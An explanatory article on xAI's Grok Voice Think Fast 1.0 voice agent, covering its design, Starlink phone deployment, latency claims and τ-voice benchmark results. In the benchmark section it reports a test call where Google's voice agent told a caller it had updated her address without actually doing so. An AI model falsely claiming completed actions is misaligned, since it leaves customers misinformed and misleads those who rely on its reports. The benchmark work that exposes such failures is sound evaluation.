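# Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0: xAI's voice agent, its benchmark scores and its work on Starlink's phone line

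## What did xAI release in April 2026?

On 23 April 2026, the American company xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 (Think Fast 1.0 for short), an AI model that talks with callers on the phone and operates a company's software during the call. Grok is xAI's name for its family of AI models and for the chatbot that runs on them. Businesses pay to use Think Fast 1.0 through xAI's API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send audio to xAI's servers and get audio back. According to xAI's announcement, *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), the model supports more than 25 languages, and its uses include customer support, phone sales, appointment booking and restaurant reservations.

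That post is dated 23 April. The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026), published a day later, reproduces a message that xAI posted on X on 23 April. Some sources, including Doolpa's *xAI Launches grok-voice-think-fast-1.0* (2026), give the date as 25 April, which is two days late.

Think Fast 1.0 is a voice agent, an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and uses software tools to act on the caller's behalf. A voice agent can look up a bill, explain it and, if the company allows, change it, whereas a phone menu ("press 2 for billing") can do little more than send the caller to the right queue.

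### Two ways to build a voice agent

The older way to build a voice agent is to chain three programs together. A transcriber turns the caller's speech into text, a text model like those behind ordinary chatbots writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

Each step takes time. Suppose the transcriber finishes 0.3 seconds after the caller stops talking, the text model needs another 0.6 seconds to write its first sentence, and the synthesiser needs 0.2 seconds to start speaking. The caller waits 1.1 seconds in silence, which on a phone line can be long enough to make people ask whether anyone is there. Engineers call this wait the time to first audio. They can shorten it by overlapping the steps, so that the synthesiser starts on the first few words while the text model is still writing the rest, but some delay remains.

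The chain also loses information about how words are spoken. "That's fine" looks the same on a transcript whether the caller is satisfied or about to cancel the contract. The chain loses information again when it replies, because the synthesiser receives only words and has to infer how a person would say them.

A speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio. Typically, a tokenizer cuts the sound into very short slices and assigns each a code, or token. The model learns to continue sequences of these tokens, much as a text model learns to continue sequences of words, and a decoder turns its output back into sound. The model doesn't have to wait for a finished transcript, so it can start replying sooner. It can also preserve pitch, pace and hesitation. LiveKit, whose software carries live audio between callers and AI models, advertises this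 as a benefit of xAI's voice technology in customer service, saying an agent can detect frustration or satisfaction in a caller's tone and adjust its response. LiveKit is xAI's partner in this product, and its claim is marketing rather than a measured result.

A company that uses a speech-to-speech model gives up some ease of checking. In a chain of separate models, everything passes through text twice. The company can store both texts and block a reply that promises a refund the company doesn't offer before the synthesiser speaks it. After a bad call, its engineers can also see which link failed. If the caller said "fifty" and the transcript reads "fifteen", the transcriber made the error. A speech-to-speech model need not produce any text in between. Developers can run a transcriber alongside it, but the transcript may differ from what the speech model understood. Holding back the audio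 until a text version has been checked also uses up some of the time that the single model saved. Companies can still supervise speech-to-speech models, but they have to build checks that the older design mostly provided already.

### What happens during a call

An invented call illustrates the remaining terms. A woman calls her internet provider for a new router because hers has died. The agent asks where to send it. "14 Mill Road," she says, then pauses and adds, "sorry, 40 Mill Road."

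The system first needs voice activity detection (VAD), which separates speech from silence and background noise to mark when somebody starts or stops talking. In the example, it detects a silence after the first "Mill Road". An agent with a crude rule, such as "reply after half a second of silence", would then talk over the caller's correction and might send the router to number 14.

To avoid this, the agent has to be good at turn-taking, which means judging whether a caller who pauses has finished speaking. The length of the silence is one clue. A complete sentence and a falling pitch also suggest that the caller is done, but someone who has given only half an account number probably has more to say.

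The agent now reads the address back, and the caller murmurs "mm-hmm" as it speaks. Linguists call this a backchannel. It shows that the listener is following and isn't trying to take over the conversation, so the agent should continue. If the caller had said "no, wait", the agent should have stopped. Voice activity detection alone cannot distinguish between the two responses because both are speech.

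To handle either of them, a system must be full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, as people do on the phone. LiteLLM's *xAI Voice Agent (Realtime API)*, a documentation page for developers, describes Think Fast 1.0 as a dedicated full-duplex model. Programs connect to it over a WebSocket, a type of internet connection that stays open in both directions, so the caller's audio can keep arriving while the agent's audio goes out.

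So far the agent has only talked. To send a router it must make a tool call, a structured request from the model to outside software. For the address, the request might look like this:

`{"name": "find_address", "arguments": {"query": "40 Mill Road"}}`

The provider's software receives the request, searches its address database and returns the full address with the postcode. The agent reads that out, the caller confirms it, and a second tool call places the order. The model has no direct access to the database or the warehouse. It writes requests, and the company's software controls whether they are carried out, so that software is the natural place to set limits on what an agent may do. In a similar demonstration from xAI's launch post, a caller corrects a spoken address, the model passes the corrected version to a lookup tool, and then it reads the result back for confirmation.

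Think Fast 1.0 is also meant to reason about the caller's problem in the background during the conversation, and xAI said at launch that this adds no delay.

### The products that came before

xAI had offered spoken conversation for some time before it courted call centres. Grok had a voice mode in xAI's mobile apps and in Tesla cars, and on 17 December 2025 the company opened the technology behind it to outside developers. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), the announcement of that service, describes it as built on the same "stack", or set of components, as the apps and the cars. xAI had trained the voice activity detection, the tokenizer and the audio models itself, from scratch. Its stated reason was control, since a company that owns every component can change any of them without waiting for a supplier. It reported an average time to first audio of less than one second, a figure that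 describes the December service and not the model that followed in April.

xAI called Tesla a "critical design partner", and its in-car assistant shows how a developer sets up a voice agent. At the start of a session, the developer's program sends a short configuration message. In xAI's sample, the message contains an instruction (the model is an in-car assistant for Tesla), the name of a voice, and a list of tools: a web search, a search of posts on X, and a navigation function that the developer supplies. With tools like these, Grok can take a spoken request for a road trip, look for recommendations on X, work out a route and add the stops. A call centre would send the same sort of message, but might replace the navigation function with an account lookup and an order form.

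The December service also followed the specification of OpenAI's competing Realtime API. This made it easier for developers who had already built voice agents on OpenAI's models to try xAI's.

Think Fast 1.0 replaced the similarly named Grok Voice Fast 1.0 as the flagship. LiteLLM lists the older model as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop building on it. After later releases, the maker also began calling Think Fast 1.0 "Grok Voice 1.0". Two newer versions have followed. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) reports that xAI's documentation listed version 2.0 as the recommended flagship by 29 July 2026, and Riley's *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (2026) reports that version 3.0 was released on 14 October.

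Developers can request a model by its exact name or by the alias "grok-voice-latest", which always points to the newest one. An agent that used the alias in the spring of 2026 ran on Think Fast 1.0. According to Riley, xAI switched such agents to version 3.0 on the day it was released, without developers changing anything. Because "Grok Voice" refers to a family of models, a test result or sales figure under that name needs a date before it can be used to judge Think Fast 1.0.

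### Two claims at the launch

xAI supported the release with two main pieces of evidence. One was a benchmark result. The company announced that Think Fast 1.0 had taken first place on τ-voice (the Greek letter is pronounced "tau"), a test in which voice agents handle 278 simulated customer-service calls. The company Sierra and a researcher at Princeton University developed it. The calls come from three lines of business, namely retail, airlines and telecoms, and include background noise, accents and interruptions. xAI's charts set the new model against its own predecessor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5. An independent run of the benchmark later produced a considerably lower score for Think Fast 1.0 than the one on the launch chart.

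As further evidence, xAI said that Grok Voice was running the phone line for Starlink, a satellite internet service, where it sold subscriptions to callers and resolved most support enquiries without a human agent.

Grok was answering Starlink's phone line before the launch. On 15 April, eight days earlier, Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026) described a hotline that connected callers immediately to an assistant, which introduced itself as an AI "powered by Grok". Starlink had until then relied heavily on online tickets and offered little direct contact, so many customers were probably choosing between the AI and a web form. An earlier model than Think Fast 1.0 may well have taken some of those first calls, but the sources don't specify the version. Tech Newsday mentions only Grok, and xAI's own post credits the phone line to "Grok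 Voice", the family name, although the post announces Think Fast 1.0 and names Starlink as a partner in building it. LiveKit's page about the Grok Voice Agent API also says Grok was already handling customers at large scale on Tesla and Starlink support lines.

### xAI, SpaceX and Starlink

The word "partner" could mislead, because xAI and Starlink have the same owner. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and also runs SpaceX, the rocket company that operates Starlink. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI (Condon and O'Brien, *Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale*, Associated Press, 2026). The purchase put Grok, Starlink and X into one company. SpaceX did not disclose the terms.

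When Think Fast 1.0 came out, its best-known user, Starlink, had been xAI's sister business for more than eleven weeks, so Starlink's adoption of Grok is weak evidence that an unrelated company would have chosen it. Tesla, the customer xAI showcased in December, is a separate company, but Musk also runs it, and it had recently announced a $2 billion investment in xAI. The Starlink deployment was still real. People with broken equipment called a public number and reached the agent, which is in some respects a harder test than a simulation. But the figures on how those calls went come from a company with a stake in both Grok and Starlink.

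xAI has changed its name to SpaceXAI since the launch. On 6 May, Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). A statement on xAI's website used the new name that day, and the change became official on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026).

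The second name change followed President Donald Trump's announcement to the United Nations General Assembly in September that American government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super", so that AI would become "super intelligence". On 4 October, a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and he answered that the company would do so (Reuters, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, 2026). Six days later he posted a screenshot of the official account under the name "SpaceX Super Intelligence" (每日经济新闻, *SpaceXAI官方账号更名*, 2026). SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) appeared under the new name on 14 October. xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI are the same developer, which was still calling itself xAI when it released Think Fast 1.0 in April.

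## How does the model reason and use tools while it talks?

Many AI models that work in text reason before they answer a hard question. They write out intermediate steps, which the user usually doesn't see, and then write the reply. They produce these steps one token at a time, so a model that needs 400 tokens of reasoning and produces 100 a second keeps the user waiting an extra four seconds. Someone typing to a chatbot will hardly mind, but a caller who hears four seconds of silence may think the call has dropped.

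A voice model can start speaking sooner by reasoning less, but it then makes more mistakes. OpenAI lets developers set how much GPT-Realtime-2, a competing speech-to-speech model, reasons before it speaks. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, the model takes 1.12 seconds to start speaking at the lowest setting and 2.33 seconds at the high setting. *Interaction Models*, the AI company Thinking Machines' announcement of a rival design, reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scores 71.8% with minimal reasoning and 96.6% with high reasoning on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions.

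### Reasoning in the background

xAI's answer was to let the reasoning continue during the speech. Grok Voice models "reason through queries while speaking", according to xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0*, the announcement of the next version. A spoken sentence lasts long enough for this to be useful. At 150 words a minute, ten words take four seconds, which is time enough for the 400 tokens in the example above. A model could also start work while the caller is still talking, since the audio arrives continuously, but xAI hasn't said whether Think Fast 1.0 does.

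Background reasoning helps much less with a question that has a one-word answer, because the agent can't take back what it has said aloud. Suppose a caller asks whether the warranty covers a broken router. If the agent says "Yes, it does" and then finds an exclusion, it has to contradict itself. It can safely open only with something that fits any conclusion, such as "Let me look at your warranty". Background reasoning is better suited to long tasks, in which the model can plan the next step while it reads out the current one.

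xAI has not disclosed the model's architecture, size or training data. Outsiders can't tell whether a single network produces hidden reasoning alongside speech, or whether a separate model does the reasoning and passes its conclusions on.

xAI's *Speech to Speech API*, the developer guide from when Think Fast 1.0 was the flagship, describes how developers can correct the pronunciation of a brand name by supplying a respelling. The system substitutes the respelling in the model's output before text-to-speech, while the written transcript keeps the normal spelling. This suggests that the reply exists as text before it becomes sound, as in the older chained design, even though xAI sells the service as speech-to-speech. This detail does not show how the model takes in the caller's voice, or whether xAI trained the text and audio parts together.

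### One address, message by message

The caller who wants a router sent to "14 Mill Road, sorry, 40 Mill Road" is a good case for following what travels over the connection. When she rings, the internet provider's program connects to xAI's servers and sends the session settings. For this call they might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "session.update",
  "session": {
    "instructions": "You replace faulty routers. Confirm the address before ordering.",
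    "voice": "eve",
    "turn_detection": {"type": "server_vad", "silence_duration_ms": 800},
    "audio": {
      "input": {"format": {"type": "audio/pcmu"}},
      "output": {"format": {"type": "audio/pcmu"}}
    },
    "tools": [{
      "type": "function",
      "name": "find_address",
      "description": "Find a postal address in the customer database",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
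        "properties": {"query": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["query"]
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The audio format is a standard one for phone lines, with 8,000 sound samples a second, while xAI's default is 24,000. The entry under "tools" gives the model the name of the lookup, its purpose and the input it needs. The program could also set the reasoning effort to either "high", the default, or "none".

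The caller's voice then travels to xAI in small pieces, each in its own message. xAI's server runs voice activity detection on them and, with the 800-millisecond setting, ends her turn once she has been quiet for that long. If she pauses for 600 milliseconds after "14 Mill Road", the server keeps waiting, and the correction arrives as part of the same turn. At a setting of 400 milliseconds, it would have ended the turn too early. But with the longer setting, the server also waits 800 milliseconds after she has finished, on this turn and every later one.

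Now the model has to work out what she meant. A program that copied her words would search for "14 Mill Road sorry 40 Mill Road". The model should instead recognise that "sorry" cancels the first number, and send a tool request with the address she intended:

```json
{
  "type": "response.function_call_arguments.done",
  "call_id": "call_7",
  "name": "find_address",
  "arguments": "{\"query\": \"40 Mill Road\"}"
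}
```

The provider's program sends back the result with the same `call_id`, so the model can match it to the request, then sends a short message asking the model to continue. The agent replies, "I have 40 Mill Road, Ashford. Is that right?" Its voice also arrives in small pieces.

The launch demonstration follows the same steps, and xAI also advertises the routine for email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. The read-back matters because a database lookup can't catch every error. It can reject a street that doesn't exist, but 14 and 40 Mill Road may both be real houses. If the model had kept the wrong number, the lookup would have succeeded, and only the caller could have caught the mistake.

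She may catch it before the agent has finished its sentence. According to xAI's *Realtime Speech to Speech*, the reference for these messages, interruptions are automatic when the server handles turn detection. The provider's program can then report how many milliseconds of the reply played, and the server deletes the rest from its record of the conversation. Without that correction, the model would continue as though she had heard the whole reply.

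Some callers' requests need several lookups, and Starlink's agent has 28 tools to choose from. The model can call several tools together, but the company's program must then return every result before asking the model to continue. If three lookups take 0.3, 0.5 and 2 seconds, running them at the same time takes 2 seconds, as long as the slowest lookup, instead of 2.8. xAI says the model sends these grouped calls before any audio response, so a slow database could still leave the caller in silence.

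Some tools run on xAI's servers instead of the developer's own computers. These tools search the web, X and documents that the developer has uploaded. The servers can also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software.

### The letter X

xAI's launch post includes one example of what the reasoning is for. The question is "Which months of the year are spelled with the letter X?" Think Fast 1.0 answers that none are. "Other Models", which xAI does not name, answer that only February is.

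The question wrongly implies that such a month exists, and a model that gives the most natural-sounding continuation will name one. Language models also tend to process words in chunks larger than single letters, which makes spelling questions harder for them than they look.

The example shows that Think Fast 1.0 got this question right at least once and that some other model got it wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate for either. Two equally good models could each produce an example like this. Suppose models A and B each answer 90 out of 100 trick questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A will be right and B wrong on about nine questions, and the reverse will be true on about nine others, so each company can pick a favorable example for its launch post.

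The example also doesn't show that reasoning made the difference, because xAI gives no answer from the same model with reasoning off. Nor is it a natural illustration of background reasoning, since the reply opens with "None" and the model therefore had to reach its conclusion before it began speaking. xAI says in this passage that the model reasons through edge cases "before responding". The reply can still be quick if that reasoning is short, but this is different from thinking while talking.

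A fairer test would use a long list of questions chosen in advance and run each one several times with reasoning on and off. Big Bench Audio at least provides such a list, and Think Fast 1.0 scored 97.1% on it.

### Does the reasoning add no delay?

In its launch post, xAI claims "zero added latency", meaning that the model takes no longer to respond when it reasons. Checking this would require timing the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and off. Callers may still have to wait, since a model that takes 1.25 seconds to start speaking in both settings has no added latency but still keeps the caller waiting 1.25 seconds.

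xAI could easily test this with the two-way reasoning switch, but its launch post gives no timings. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, published one figure for Think Fast 1.0, an average of 1.25 seconds to first audio. The table compares this figure with Artificial Analysis' results for other models. Aigazine reported the December 2025 results, xAI reported those for version 2.0, and the two sources cited at the start of this section reported some of the OpenAI results.

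| Model and reasoning setting | Time to first audio | Big Bench Audio score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent API (December 2025) | 0.78 s | 92.3% |
| Think Fast 1.0 | 1.25 s | 97.1% |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 0.70 s | 97.2% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.82 s | 81.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 1.12 s | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 2.33 s | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 2.98 s | 96.6% |

The comparison with OpenAI and Google is the best support for xAI's claim. Think Fast 1.0 began speaking about as soon as GPT-Realtime-2 did with minimal reasoning, yet it was as accurate as GPT-Realtime-2 with high reasoning. That pattern is expected if some of the model's thinking adds no delay, but faster hardware or a more efficient model could also produce it. xAI's December service had already combined a high score with a short delay.

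Think Fast 1.0 was slower than that December service. xAI had claimed an average of less than one second for the earlier service, which is consistent with the measured 0.78 seconds. Think Fast 1.0 took 1.25 seconds, or 60% longer. Reasoning is an obvious possible cause, but a larger model or busier servers could have the same effect, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which was responsible.

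Version 2.0 cut the delay to 0.70 seconds. It also used 40% as many reasoning tokens as Think Fast 1.0 in the median response, according to xAI. If reasoning added nothing to Think Fast 1.0's delay, something other than the cut in reasoning must have made version 2.0 faster. In October, SpaceXSI claimed a delay of "under one second" for version 3.0.

xAI does credit the shorter reasoning with one improvement in speed. In version 2.0, it says, tool calls are "snappier" and usually run before the agent's first sentence ends. This implies that longer reasoning had been holding up tool calls in Think Fast 1.0, along with any answer that depended on them. The launch claim may well be true of the first sound the caller hears. It is probably not true of the time until she gets her answer.

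Time to first audio can't distinguish between those two. An agent that says "Let me check that" after half a second and gives the answer six seconds later scores better than one that answers in full after one second. The phrase is still useful because the caller knows from it that someone is there. OpenAI offers similar phrases as an option in GPT-Realtime-2.

The 1.25 seconds is also an average over the Big Bench Audio questions, not over phone calls, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions include puzzles about who is lying and whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Taking down a caller's address requires less reasoning, but the call has to cross a phone network and may have to wait for a database.

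Twilio, which sells phone connections to software developers, estimates in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* that a chained agent on a phone line takes about 1.1 seconds to reply. That includes 350 milliseconds for transcription, 375 for the language model and 100 for speech synthesis, and most of the rest is spent moving and buffering the audio. The comparison is rough because Twilio's figure is a planning estimate for a simple system, but Think Fast 1.0 doesn't appear to have started its replies any sooner than a well-built chain would have. If its background reasoning works as described, its advantage was that it could do more reasoning in a similar wait.

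### Rival designs for thinking while speaking

xAI called reasoning during speech a "unique characteristic" of Grok Voice models when it announced version 2.0 in July. Thinking Machines had published a design with the same aim in May, and OpenAI released one in July. Both companies explained far more about how theirs work than xAI did.

Thinking Machines divides the job between two models. An "interaction model" conducts the conversation in 200-millisecond slices, taking in one slice of the caller's audio and producing one of its own. Silences and interruptions are part of its audio input, so it needs no separate detector to mark the end of a turn. It has to be fast, which limits its size. Thinking Machines says the model has 276 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which 12 billion are active at a time, and that its larger models are still too slow for the task.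 Sean Goedecke wrote on his website that a model fast enough to work in such short slices can't be particularly intelligent.

For harder questions, the interaction model therefore sends the whole conversation to a slower background model, keeps talking in the meantime, and works the results in as they arrive. Thinking Machines published a comparison of accuracy with and without the background model, which xAI did not do for its own system. On Big Bench Audio, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model's help. Thinking Machines also reports a turn-taking delay of 0.40 seconds, but that comes from a different test, and it reports no matching figure with the background model running. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only selected partners could use the preview when it appeared.

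GPT-Live, which OpenAI released directly to ChatGPT's users, divides the work in the same way. Its voice model chooses many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). At launch it passed harder work to GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* how they kept the handover from interrupting the conversation. Audio travels on a separate path, so a slow tool delays only its own result. The system also loads the conversation into the background model when the call begins, so that model doesn't have to read it all when the first hard question comes.

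Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that the voice model can keep the exchange going only for a short while and "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They therefore counted the time spent on routing, reasoning and tools as part of the agent's responsiveness, whereas xAI's launch claim covers only the delay before the agent replies.

Because GPT-Live splits the work between two models, OpenAI can upgrade the background model without replacing the voice. But the voice model has to detect which questions are beyond it, and when it misses one, the caller gets the weaker model's answer. Think Fast 1.0 runs the same risk if it contains a handover of this kind, but xAI hasn't disclosed whether it does.

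The designs differ more visibly in how they decide when to reply. OpenAI and Thinking Machines leave the decision to the voice model. In the automatic mode that xAI documents, a detector ends the caller's turn after a period of silence, and the model then replies. Although Think Fast 1.0 is full-duplex, it still depends on a silence setting the developer has to choose.

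## How does the τ-voice benchmark test a voice agent?

τ-voice measures whether a voice agent completes the caller's task. An agent that responds quickly and lets the caller finish speaking can still fail, for example by sending a router to the wrong address. Soham Ray, Keshav Dhandhania and Victor Barres of Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton University describe the benchmark in *τ-Voice* (2026). Sierra released it on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's news page, five weeks before xAI launched Think Fast 1.0.

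### Tasks with a checkable result

The 278 tasks come from τ-bench, Sierra's earlier series of tests for text-based agents. Retail and telecoms have 114 tasks each, and air travel has 50. In each task, the agent gets a policy to follow, a set of tools and a database of invented customers. A retail agent, for example, can change or cancel a pending order, exchange delivered goods and update a customer's address.

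The retail policy requires the agent to identify the caller first, by email address or by name and zip code, even if the caller volunteers a user ID. The agent must describe each change and get a "yes" before making it. It can change the items in an order only once, so if it acts on the first request before asking whether there is a second, it can't make the second change.

After the call, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The agent may look things up in any order, but it must make every required change with the right details. Some tasks also require it to give the caller certain information. A call passes only if the database is correct and the agent has conveyed any required information, according to *tau-Voice*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the benchmark.

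Under this method, an agent that says "I've updated your address" without calling the tool fails. But looking at a record doesn't change it, so an agent that reads one customer's order to another customer could still pass. An agent that skips the confirmation but happens to make the right change could also pass.

Sierra's blog post *𝜏-voice* emphasises that the benchmark's tasks, tools, policies and scoring program are identical to those in the text version. A gap between a text score and a voice score therefore can't come from harder tasks. Keeping the same policies also means that some rules suit text better than speech. The retail policy allows only one tool call at a time and forbids the agent to talk to the customer while making one. On a real phone line, grouping lookups and saying a few words during the wait would both help.

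### How a simulated call works

The simulation divides a call into ticks of 200 milliseconds. In each tick, the agent and the caller's side each receive 200 milliseconds of the other's audio. Either can be silent, and both can talk at once.

A voice model often produces sound faster than a phone can play it, so the simulator stores the surplus in a buffer. At each tick, the simulator adds any new audio to the end of the buffer, plays the first 200 milliseconds and keeps the rest for the next tick. When the caller interrupts, the simulator empties the buffer, so the caller never hears the rest of the sentence.

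GPT-4.1, a text model from OpenAI, plays the caller. It has a short script with the reason for the call and the facts the caller knows or has forgotten. It is told to answer tersely, volunteer little and spell names letter by letter when asked. Speech software from ElevenLabs reads each line aloud in one of seven voices.

The simulated caller reads a transcript from the agent's own model instead of listening to the audio. The transcript often arrives ahead of the sound, so the simulator releases the text in proportion to the audio played. This stops the caller from answering a question before the agent has spoken it. For example, once 40% of a sentence has played, the caller has the first 40% of its characters.

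Normally the caller waits for one second of silence before replying. Every two seconds, GPT-4.1 also decides whether the caller should interrupt the agent or murmur "mm-hmm". If the agent interrupts the caller, the caller keeps talking for another second and then stops.

Ray and colleagues tested the agents under two main conditions:

| Feature of the call | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Two, with standard American accents | Five, most with strong foreign accents |
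| Phone-line compression | Yes | Yes |
| Background noise | None | Street, traffic, television or people talking |
| Sudden noises, such as a car horn or a dog | None | About one a minute |
| Lost audio | None | About 2% on average, in bursts |
| Muffled speech | None | 20% of the caller's utterances |
| Coughs, sneezes and remarks to other people | None | About 0.7 a minute |
| Interruptions and backchannels | None | Yes |

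The background noise is noticeable but not severe, at 15 decibels below the caller's voice, which means the voice has about 32 times as much power. The sudden noises range from 10 decibels below the voice to 5 above it. At its loudest, the car horn has about three times the power of the speech it covers.

The simulator drops audio in clusters, as a poor mobile connection does. It switches between a good state, in which it drops nothing, and a bad state, in which the chance of a loss is 20%. Each loss removes 150 milliseconds of audio. In ordinary conversation a listener can often guess what was lost, but a gap that long can remove most of a letter when somebody is spelling a name.

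### A three-minute call about a jigsaw

Ray and colleagues print in full one Realistic retail call handled by Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash. The caller, Mei Patel, has a Sichuan accent and is calling from a busy street. She has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that is too hard for her child and wants the easiest one instead. She also thinks she mistyped her address and wants it corrected everywhere. She doesn't remember her email address.

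She explains both problems in her first turn, and the agent talks over her twice. It then searches for the account of "pat.doe@example.com", an address nobody has given it, and finds no customer. When it asks for her name and zip code, she gets as far as "M, E, I. Last name: P" before it interrupts again. She spells the rest, and one minute into the call the agent has found her account.

The agent asks which problem she would like to tackle first. She interrupts to say "Jigsaw first," but the agent is silent for 5.2 seconds, so she repeats the request. Later she says "Give me a moment" to somebody beside her, and the agent replies as if she were speaking to it. When she murmurs "mm-hmm" as a backchannel during its description of the 500-piece puzzles, it correctly carries on, then asks whether she wants to exchange hers for one of them.

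"Yes, please," she says. Another 5.2 seconds of silence follow, and the agent doesn't place the exchange. She then corrects the address on file from 443 Maple Drive to 445, and the agent updates her profile. She asks it to use the new address for her orders too. It offers to update one of them, she agrees, and it tells her that it has done so, but it has made no tool call. She thanks it and hangs up 2 minutes and 59 seconds into the call.

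The task required four changes: the address in her profile, the address on each of two orders, and the jigsaw. The agent made only the first, and the benchmark gives no partial credit, so the call scores zero. The caller left believing that at least her address was sorted out, and someone reading only the transcript would think so too.

### Scores for the task and for the conversation

The headline measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly on a single attempt. The paper's overall figures match a simple average of the scores in the three domains. With that weighting, each of the 50 airline tasks, out of 278 tasks in total, counts for more than twice as much as a retail or telecoms task. Pass@1 doesn't show whether an agent would succeed every time it met the same problem, so researchers use a stricter measure, pass^k, to test that.

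Four further measures describe the conversation:

- **Responsiveness** is the average of two rates: how often the agent responds when the caller finishes a turn, and how often it stops within two seconds when the caller interrupts.
- **Latency** is the average of two delays, the time the agent takes to begin a reply and the time it takes to fall silent after an interruption.
- **Interruption** is the number of times the agent starts talking before the caller has finished, as a percentage of the caller's turns. It can exceed 100%, because an agent can cut in more than once per turn.
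- **Selectivity** is the average rate at which the agent correctly ignores backchannels, coughs and similar noises, and remarks meant for someone else.

None of these measures is enough by itself. An agent that reacted to every sound would be perfectly responsive but have no selectivity, and one that never spoke would never interrupt.

### The first results

Ray and colleagues tested one voice model each from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The xAI model was the Grok Voice Agent API of December 2025, the predecessor of Think Fast 1.0. The data in the last four columns of the table come from Realistic calls.

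| Developer | Pass@1, Clean | Pass@1, Realistic | Latency | Responsiveness | Interruption | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

OpenAI's GPT-5, reasoning in text, completed 85% of the same tasks. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%. So in March 2026 the best voice agent did slightly worse on clean audio than GPT-4.1 did in text, and on realistic audio it completed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.

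Most of the gap between GPT-5 and the xAI and OpenAI voice agents was present before any noise was added. xAI's model scored 34 percentage points below GPT-5 in Clean calls and lost about another 12 in Realistic ones, so better noise filtering could have closed only a small part of the gap. But GPT-5 is a different system from any of the voice agents, so the comparison mixes the effect of speech with the effect of the model. Testing chained agents built on a strong text model would help separate the two. Sierra's software supports such agents, but the paper includes no results for them.

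xAI's first place was narrow. With 278 tasks and a score near 50%, chance alone typically moves a result by about three points, and xAI led OpenAI by two in Clean calls and three in Realistic ones. The lead also came from a single domain. In telecoms, xAI's model completed 58% of the Clean tasks against OpenAI's 28%, and even beat GPT-4.1's 34% in text. In retail, OpenAI was well ahead, with 71% to xAI's 48%. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks a second time, and over the two runs together OpenAI scored 67.5% and xAI 50%, so that difference is solid.

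These baseline figures from early 2026 went out of date quickly. By the time Sierra published its blog post in May, its leaderboard had Think Fast 1.0 at 67%.

### xAI's earlier model, accents and interruptions

To find out which difficulties did the damage, Ray and colleagues took the Clean retail calls and added one group of features at a time. For xAI's December model the results were:

| Retail calls | xAI's pass@1 |
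|---|---|
| Clean | 48% |
| With noise and poor audio only | 46% |
| With the varied accents only | 30% |
| With interruptions, backchannels and stray sounds only | 52% |
| With everything (Realistic) | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points, meaning it completed over a third fewer tasks. The same voices lowered the score of OpenAI's model by 11 points and Google's by 1. If real callers had the same experience, xAI's agent would have failed many people because of their accents.

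Ray and colleagues call this finding "indicative rather than definitive", because speech software produced the accents from written descriptions, without recordings of real speakers. The descriptions also specify traits other than accent. One calls for a slow, distracted voice that sounds far away, and another for fast speech and merely acceptable audio quality. A model might therefore do badly because of the distance or the pace, even if it handles a Bengali accent well.

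The accent effect in the table may well be real, but its size is uncertain. The model scored nine points higher with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone, even though the full condition includes the same accents. The paper suggests that the added features partly compensate, but doesn't explain how. Some of the difference is probably chance, since nine points is only about ten of the 114 tasks.

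The evidence that the model interrupts callers is clearer. In Realistic conditions, it interrupted 84 times per 100 caller turns, compared with 14 for OpenAI's model. In Clean conditions, it interrupted 44 times, compared with once for OpenAI's. This could happen if the model is set to reply after a short silence, since the simulated callers hesitate and restart their sentences, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

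xAI's agent was better at carrying on when it should. It ignored 93% of backchannels, whereas OpenAI's agent ignored 2% and so stopped for almost every "mm-hmm". Remarks to other people gave xAI's model more trouble, and it ignored only 21% of them.

It is hard to tell how much the interruptions hurt the task score. In the retail calls that added only natural turn-taking, xAI's score rose slightly, from 48% to 52%. A simulated caller repeats what it said when the agent cuts it off, and the scoring doesn't measure annoyance.

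### Why the calls failed

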